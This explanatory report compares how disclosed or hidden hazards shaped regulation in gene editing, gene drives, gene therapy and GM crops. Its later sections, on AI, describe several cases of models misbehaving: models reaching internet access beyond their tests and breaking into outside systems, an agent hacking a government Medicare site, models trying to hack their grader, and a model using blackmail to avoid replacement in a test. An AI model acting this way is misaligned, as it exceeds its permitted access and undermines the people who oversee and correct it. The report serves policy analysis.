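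Academic scientists have also moved closer to the limit. In 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported editing human embryos, which it didn't intend to implant, with base editing, a technique that swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Most of the embryos were mixtures of edited and unedited cells, and when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA, the embryos stopped developing. Private and foreign funders paid for the work. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such experiments in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. Egli replied that the toxicity his team had found was a reason not to edit embryos without a medical need.

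### Treatments for patients

Despite the embryo dispute, the FDA cleared Lanphier's own company, Sangamo, to test gene editing for haemophilia within about a year of the warning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Third Rail of the CRISPR Moonshot*. Scientists at an international summit in December 2015 also distinguished between heritable and non-heritable editing. Their statement would have allowed the edited white blood cells that had just saved a baby with leukaemia, but not a treatment that also altered her eggs, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

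Chinese doctors gave a patient CRISPR-edited cells for the first time in 2016. By February 2025 the trade publication *CRISPR Medicine News* was tracking about 250 clinical trials of gene-editing treatments, more than 150 of them active. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine grew from over 200 member organisations at the time of the 2015 warning to more than 400 ten years later, though many of its members don't do gene editing.

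Britain approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the United States followed in December. It treats sickle-cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack. Its US launch price was $2.2 million, which probably keeps more patients from it than any research rule does.

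In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for his mutation. His liver could not clear ammonia from his blood, a condition that often kills infants. The researchers developed the treatment in about six months, and the FDA took a week to allow it. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, although his doctors did not call him cured.

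Regulators eased some of the rules for gene therapies. In April 2019, five months after He's announcement, NIH ended its own review of gene-therapy trials and left the job to the FDA and local committees. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders outlined a route to approval for treatments made for one person or a handful of people. In 2026 the House committee that kept the clause against embryo editing also urged the FDA to support genetically modified cell therapies and make trial applications more predictable, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 2*.

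An accident in a somatic trial also led to a narrow response. In October 2025 a patient suffered severe liver damage after receiving Intellia's experimental treatment, and later died. The FDA halted two trials of that treatment while other companies' trials continued, and it let one of the two resume in January 2026.

### The clear line and the demand for treatment

The restriction probably stayed narrow because lawmakers had a clear line between somatic and germline editing, and because patients wanted somatic treatments. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because patients also have much less need for embryo editing. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant one without the disease, which Lanphier and colleagues considered a much better option than editing.

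Mitochondrial replacement helps to separate the two explanations because it makes the kind of inherited change that the limits forbid, and some patients badly want it. The United States did not make an exception for them. In Britain, affected families campaigned for the technique, and Parliament voted on it separately, legalising it while keeping the ban on other inherited changes. Patient demand can therefore change what is allowed, but probably only if politicians consider the treatment on its own.

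Somatic editing also has possible uses that no patient has asked for. Polcz and Lewis imagine courts offering violent offenders an edit to a gene linked with aggression, and complain that the 2015 debate ignored such possibilities. Congress ignored them too, although it could have banned these uses and still allowed treatment. This suggests that medical demand was not the only thing protecting somatic editing, but the evidence is weak because nobody had tried to edit offenders and legislators had little reason to think about it.

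The line between heritable and non-heritable changes probably explains most of why the limits stayed narrow, while demand better explains why regulators later eased the rules for therapy. Legislators could write the line into a budget clause in a few words, because whether a change can be inherited is usually a question of fact. Companies developing somatic treatments also had a strong interest in defending it. But the law does not always follow biological distinctions, as the EU court's 2018 ruling on gene-edited plants showed.

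### Gene drives

CRISPR also made a different kind of inherited change possible, the gene drive. A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive includes instructions for an editor that cuts the matching chromosome inherited from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Scientists could use this to spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying malaria, or one that shrinks the mosquito population by making females infertile.

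Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a large population carry a drive, that the animals mate at random, and that the drive always copies itself and does no harm. Then:

share of copies without the drive after *n* generations = 0.99^(2^*n*)

After five generations the drive is in about 28% of the copies, and after nine, more than 99%. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Real drives spread less effectively because copying sometimes fails and some animals develop resistance, but this potential for rapid spread is why a small escape from a laboratory could matter.

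In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, Church and colleagues published two articles, one describing how to build gene drives with CRISPR and one in *Science* on the risks and the gaps in regulation. They had not yet built a drive in an animal and wanted public discussion and safeguards first, including a second drive that could overwrite a faulty one. Campaigners had not yet taken up the subject either, which makes this one of the clearest cases of early disclosure among the five technologies and their offshoots.

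The first CRISPR gene drive in an animal came less than a year later. In March 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, reported that a drive in fruit flies had passed to about 97% of offspring. They had developed the idea independently, so it would not have stayed secret for long even if Esvelt's group had said nothing. That summer both groups joined other researchers in recommending that laboratories use more than one method to stop drives from escaping. This requested limit let the experiments continue. In 2016 the US National Academies advised that gene drives were not ready for release but supported more research, including carefully controlled field trials. In 2017 the US military's research agency announced $65 million for work on safer gene editing, including ways to control and reverse drives.

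In 2017 Esvelt said it had been a mistake to suggest that conservationists might use ordinary self-spreading drives against invasive species, because such drives could probably spread to places where people wanted to keep the animals. He continued to support research on versions that would die out after a limited spread.

Campaigners backed by more than 160 organisations asked for a moratorium on gene drives at the UN biodiversity conference in Mexico in December 2016, but governments declined. In ETC Group (2016), the campaigners described the outcome as a warning against "a risky new genetic extinction technology". They tried again in 2018, and governments agreed instead that anyone planning a release should assess its risks case by case and, where appropriate, obtain the consent of affected communities. Several African governments opposed a moratorium. Malaria kills about 600,000 people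 a year, most of them African children, so demand for a treatment or preventive probably mattered, as it did for gene therapy.

In 2024 the UN meeting adopted voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives, which placed no new legal duty on researchers. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) welcomed the guidance as a turning point. In August 2026 Third World Network reported that negotiators had left major differences over synthetic biology more broadly unresolved. The conference in Armenia that October adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risks of modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) mentions no moratorium.

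The campaigners came closest to a moratorium in October 2025, at a congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. A motion to pause the genetic engineering of wild species, including with gene drives, narrowly failed. The members instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology that lets research continue, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. A moratorium would not have bound any country, but it could have made conservation groups and their funders unwilling to support the work. The close vote shows that conservationists were much more divided than the UN's decisions suggested.

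One country, Burkina Faso, did stop a project. Target Malaria, an international research group funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, had worked there since 2012 and hoped eventually to use gene drives in the country. On 11 August 2025 it released modified mosquitoes in a village, with permission from national regulators. The mosquitoes carried a gene that made most of their offspring male, but no gene drive, so the change would have disappeared from the wild population by itself. Less than two weeks later the military government halted the project and ordered its samples destroyed.

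Local campaigners had opposed Target Malaria for years, false stories about the mosquitoes had spread online, and many people distrusted a foreign-funded project. The government did not cite the scientists' 2014 warning, and there is little reason to think the warning played a part. The government stopped the research even though Burkina Faso has one of the world's heaviest burdens of malaria and the mosquitoes were a safer kind that carried no gene drive.

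## Hazards that were hidden or reported late

In 1999, a participant died in a gene therapy trial whose investigators had not fully reported earlier signs of danger, and the death set the field back. When a hidden hazard becomes known, developers have to deal with anger at their silence as well as the harm itself.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia. Drugs and a strict diet kept it under control. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania safety trial that might eventually help babies born with the fatal form but would not cure him. Doctors infused his liver with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

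The researchers reported Gelsinger's death at once, but they had been less open about earlier problems. The FDA found that previous patients had suffered liver reactions so serious that the team should have stopped and consulted the agency. The consent form Gelsinger signed did not mention that monkeys had died after higher doses of a similar virus. The FDA also said that his blood ammonia level should have excluded him from the trial. James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with an interest in the work, and he and the university both held shares in it.

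Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors for weeks after his son died. He turned against them that autumn as he learned about the monkeys and the earlier patients, and he sued the following year. This timing suggests that he was angry about the omissions and not only grieving his son's death.

In January 2000 the FDA suspended all of the institute's human trials, and the university later ended human testing there. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital, without admitting wrongdoing, paid a total of just over $1 million to settle government allegations that the researchers had misrepresented their findings. Wilson accepted a ban on leading human trials until 2010. If the team had reported the liver reactions when they occurred, the FDA would probably have paused one trial.

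Researchers outside Pennsylvania had also failed to report problems to NIH. After the death, NIH asked others who used the same type of virus for their records, and received reports of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had previously told NIH about only 39 of these, although its rules required them to report such events immediately. Many of the patients had already been gravely ill, so their diseases may have caused much of the harm. Researchers had told the FDA about many of the events, but the FDA kept such reports confidential. NIH discussed them in public, and some companies had asked it to keep theirs secret.

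In March 2000 the two agencies announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials and regular safety meetings. The government also proposed fines of up to $250,000 for researchers who broke the rules on consent and $1 million for their institutions, but Congress never approved them.

The effect on the field as a whole is harder to measure. Researchers began close to 100 trials worldwide in 2000, somewhat fewer than in 1999. Investors became wary, though biotechnology shares crashed that spring anyway. Wilson's laboratory turned to finding safer viruses, and one of them later carried the gene in an approved treatment for spinal muscular atrophy.

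Prompt reporting did not spare gene therapy from restrictions either. In 2002 a French team announced that a child it had treated for an immune disorder had developed leukaemia, apparently because the virus used in the treatment had inserted its gene in a dangerous place. After a second case in January 2003, the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used similar viruses in blood stem cells, more than it had suspended in Pennsylvania. The FDA based the 2003 suspension on a shared biological risk and soon let trials resume case by case, whereas in Pennsylvania it had suspended every trial at one institute because it no longer trusted the people running them.

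### StarLink maize in taco shells

StarLink was a GM maize that made its own insecticide. In 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for food, because people digest the insecticidal protein slowly, which meant it might cause allergies. Aventis, the company responsible for it, had to make sure farmers kept the harvest out of the food supply. Many farmers later said nobody had told them about the restriction.

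In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink maize in taco shells from an American supermarket. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and manufacturers eventually recalled about 300 products. Aventis gave up its licence to sell StarLink and helped buy back the crop. It and other companies later agreed to pay farmers $110 million and consumers $9 million. Farmers who had never planted StarLink lost money too. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the contamination lowered the price of American maize by almost 7% for at least a year.

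Government scientists tested the blood of people who thought the maize had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. The discovery of an unapproved food therefore caused the losses, even though no injury had been proven.

StarLink is only partly a case of concealment. The allergy question was public from the start. Aventis failed to report that its controls weren't working, though it may not have known this. The EPA stopped approving GM crops for use only as animal feed. The FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a GM food, but never made the rule final. Neither measure restricted research, and the GM share of American maize rose from 25% in 2000 to 34% in 2002.

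Four years later another maize company, Syngenta, had a similar problem and reported it. In December 2004 it told American regulators that it had been selling seed of an unapproved maize, Bt10, by mistake since 2001. The public learned of it from *Nature* the following March. Syngenta paid fines of about $1.9 million, and American regulators ordered no food recall, though the EU demanded proof that some feed shipments were free of Bt10. The comparison favours reporting, but regulators had less reason to worry about Bt10 because it made the same insecticidal protein as a maize they had already approved for food.

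### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, hacked a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Before hacking the Medicare site, the agent had tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. The site held no sensitive information, and the government believed that the agent had not seen anyone's personal data, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

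OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach. It seems not to have known for much of that time, since its security team recorded the breach only during a later review of billions of agent runs. But the team had recorded it by 12 August, and OpenAI waited at least 29 more days before emailing the government on 10 September. The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first noticed it the next afternoon. The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

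Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay by saying the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to pass on partial information. Nothing he told the inquiry suggests that OpenAI kept quiet because it feared regulation. On the day the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public, Sam Altman and other AI executives had been asking the United Nations for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

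Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern" about the breach and "disappointment" about the delay, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). He called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response.

The delay probably turned a small breach into a larger political dispute. In November Albanese said the direct implications had been minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's investigation, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. But an AI agent hacking a government website would have alarmed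 ministers even if OpenAI had called them the same day.

### What Australia has proposed

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November Albanese announced plans for a regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Parliament has not passed any of these plans, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports the only measure in the table below that is already under way, which concerns the government's own computers.

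| Measure | Complaint it mainly answers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of outdated government systems | The breach | Ordered in September |
| Independent evaluation of AI models | The breach | Announced, not law |
| Security controls during development and use | The breach | Announced, not law |
| Rapid reporting of incidents to the government | The delay | Announced, not law |
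| A regulator that can enforce large penalties | Both | Announced, not law |
| A crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model | The breach | Under consideration |
| Criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules | Both | Under consideration |

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but those on compulsory reporting and the changes to criminal law commit ministers only to "consider" these measures.

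Australia was also moving towards regulation before anyone in its government knew of the breach. In July Albanese announced an AI office in his own department and an end to handling AI case by case, which the opposition called more bureaucracy, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). In The Nightly's *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*, he defended the idea of national standards, while a Greens senator was already asking for an independent regulator. The breach and the delay seem to have made these existing plans tougher and given ministers an example to cite.

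None of the proposals would halt AI research. The duty to report is the closest to a direct response to OpenAI's silence, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. The security controls could affect research more, because they would apply while companies are still developing a model. There is good reason to apply them that early, because the Medicare breach happened during OpenAI's internal training and testing, and a rule about products on sale would not have covered it.

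### Companies that confessed and companies that were caught

Studies of many companies give a better idea of how much they lose by staying silent than a few famous scandals do. The closest comparison is a 2018 study of cyberattacks on American companies by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a company disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that the company had withheld.

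The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price more even if the company had announced them promptly. Severity therefore explains part of the fivefold gap, though how much can't be determined from the study. The gap doesn't mean that hiding an attack makes it five times as costly.

Regulators seem to reward companies that report their own violations, though not always. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that American environmental regulators paid less attention to companies that had voluntarily disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. Those companies also obeyed the rules better afterwards, so the regulators' trust was reasonable. The results are more mixed in financial regulation. Rebecca Files reported in 2012 that, among American companies that had corrected their published accounts, those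 that cooperated were more likely to face a sanction, perhaps because they had helped investigators build a case, but their fines were lower.

These results broadly agree with the stealing-thunder experiments, in which people trusted a wrongdoer slightly more if he confessed first. But these results concern penalties, inspections and share prices, and none of the researchers measured whether a government later restricted a whole field of research.

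### Hazards that never come out

All these comparisons leave out hazards that developers hid successfully, because nobody can study them. The known cases of concealment, including Gelsinger, StarLink and the Medicare portal, are the ones that failed, so judging from them alone would overstate how often hidden hazards come out.

The cyberattack figures can illustrate how the chance of discovery affects a company's incentive to disclose. Suppose that disclosure costs a company 0.7% of its value, discovery by outsiders costs 3.6%, and an attack that stays hidden costs nothing. Hiding the attack then costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 0.7 ÷ 3.6, or about 19%. Disclosing a severe attack would cost more than 0.7%, so hiding it could cost less even if the chance of discovery is above 19%.

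Concealment can also benefit the people who choose it, even if it eventually ruins their company. In the 1930s, executives at American asbestos companies discussed keeping evidence of lung disease quiet. Lawsuits uncovered their letters in the 1970s, and Johns-Manville, the largest producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By then, its leaders from the 1930s had enjoyed decades of profits and had long since left the company.

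The Medicare breach supports this objection too. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent the email. If OpenAI had said nothing, it might have avoided the apology, the inquiry and some of the proposed penalties. But it would have struggled to keep the breach secret indefinitely, because it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, and any of their security teams might have asked who else was affected.

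One way around the problem is to count complaints from everyone who might have been harmed, including people who would otherwise never have found out. Allen Kachalia and colleagues did this in 2010 for the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when they were at fault. Per patient visit, new claims fell by about 36% and lawsuits by about 65%. If secrecy had protected the hospitals, claims should have risen as patients learned of errors they would have missed. The offers of compensation may explain some of the fall, and malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan.

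AI companies can hide some hazards more easily than hospitals can, because patients can often tell when something has gone wrong. This is especially true of dangerous behaviour that occurs in internal tests and never reaches an outside computer. The Australian review noted that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. Outsiders have little chance of finding such behaviour unless an employee talks or someone has a legal right to inspect, so developers have the strongest financial reason to stay silent about hazards that only they can see.

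## What AI developers have disclosed and what followed

Despite that incentive, AI developers have disclosed many hazards that outsiders would have struggled to find. These disclosures go back to 2019 and became far more frequent and alarming in 2026. By early December 2026, two American states had passed reporting laws and politicians had proposed much more, but the clearest halt to frontier research was one OpenAI imposed on itself.

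### From GPT-2 to the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news and spam, and released one less than a tenth of the size. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some complained that they couldn't check its results.

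OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was voluntary and applied to the model's release, not to research. Legislators did not restrict language models, and in 2020 OpenAI announced a successor more than 100 times as large.

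The next major disclosure came from the heads of several AI companies, though not from Meta. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, signed it. According to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the risk seriously.

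The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll, taken before the statement came out, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The three executives' signatures on the statement can't have influenced those respondents, but some of them may have heard about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which came out in March.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies that trained the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. The order did not stop anyone from training a model. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more concerned after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, so the developers' warnings were not the only influence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January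 2025.

### Tests, a restricted model and real break-ins

Developers had also begun to publish tests in which their own models behaved badly. In May 2025 Anthropic described one in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. A month later Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and other developers. Anthropic had designed these scenarios to leave the models few other options, and knew of no real case of such blackmail.

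In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

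Within about a week, the US government made Anthropic suspend public access to its Mythos-class models over national security concerns. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review.

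Two months after Anthropic announced that its models were unusually good at hacking, the government restricted them. Of all the AI cases, this looks most like a punishment for disclosure. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that officials never explained the restrictions. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a security risk, so the government had another possible motive. The order restricted access to products but did not forbid Anthropic to keep developing models.

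In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their confined environment during an evaluation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI said the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information that would let them cheat, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

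By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The breach of Australia's Medicare portal became public in the same period.

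These reports disclosed hazards, but only after the events they described had happened. They also left out some of what OpenAI's managers had known. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

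### The calls to slow down

In early June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work. That month Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Until then Anthropic had mostly sought laws requiring companies to publish information, but Amodei now argued that such laws were not enough.

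In late July, Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The warning that attracted the most attention came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving the industry after working at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, wrote three days later that he had left a safety team to hold AI companies to account.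 If a company doesn't disclose a hazard, its employees may still do so, in words it doesn't control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

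Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, offering them desks, badges and laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The US government might have to waive competition law to let them do so.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

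Altman quickly promised to adopt the first step too. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

These requested limits are milder than a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean stopping model training, and that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling later models from the weak ones of that time. In Part 2, published in November, he set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Only the last two would clearly delay research. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. Coxon had called for a pause, so the people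 giving these warnings disagreed on the remedy.

In late September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google. The training pause directly limited research, and OpenAI presented it as its own decision.

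### California and New York

California came close to restricting research in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Its stated reason was the danger that AI would help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

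The Center for AI Safety was behind the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill, which was the most ambitious state bill to follow the statement. Among the companies whose leaders had signed the statement, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

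Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it might hold back innovation. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they cited AI companies' own accounts of their models' growing capabilities as evidence that the risks had increased. Developers' disclosures therefore contributed fairly directly to the law that followed.

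Newsom signed that law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The law doesn't require anyone to delay an experiment or a training run.

New York followed a similar course. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after winning amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. New York's law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

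Both states began with a bill that could have kept a model off the market and ended with one that requires companies to publish and report information. Developers' warnings did not become milder over that period, yet SB 53 was less strict than SB 1047, which suggests that graver warnings do not reliably produce tougher laws.

### Washington and London

Congress first tried to reduce regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It voted hours before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the results of the blackmail test. In June Amodei began a New York Times article opposing the ban by describing that test. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The senators who led the opposition talked mostly about children and musicians, whom some state laws protected, so the test probably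 had little influence.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. His executive order could not repeal a state's law by itself.

The White House answered the warnings of September 2026 with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'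 Safety Accord* (2026). Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

The strongest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It would restrict research far more than Amodei had asked, and Anthropic would see it as backlash, though it is roughly what Coxon requested.

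The timing suggests that the warnings that month contributed to the bill, but Sanders had raised concerns about AI before then. In October 2025 he published a report estimating that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and that December he called for a moratorium on new data centres. His concern about jobs also draws partly on developers' warnings, since he has quoted Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

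Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The ban addresses the same danger as the speed limits Amodei wants, but it would stop research that they would only slow.

Anthropic has been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

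On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction, which is also the first danger in Amodei's essay. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham's office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which would by itself stop research. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British law on AI.

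| Measure | Would it restrict research? | Danger or event it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Partly, through conditions on training large models | Weapons and cyberattacks | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No, it requires publication and reporting | Catastrophic risks, including those in companies' own reports | In force since January 2026 |
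| RAISE Act, New York | No, after amendments | Mass casualties or very costly damage | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | No, it would have removed rules | Differing state rules | Senate rejected it in July 2025 |
| Order against state AI laws | No | Differing state rules | Signed in December 2025 |
| Limits on Anthropic's Mythos-class models | No, they limited access to products | National security, without further explanation | Lifted in June 2026 |
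| White House Accord | No, and it is voluntary | AI agents that hacked outside systems | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Superintelligent AI | Introduced, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Only if a court accepted that catastrophe was imminent | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Under revision |
| Manchester Compact | No | Loss of human control | Proposed |

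### Jobs, data centres, incidents and warnings

According to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, most Americans want "to slow development but not stop it". Respondents were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

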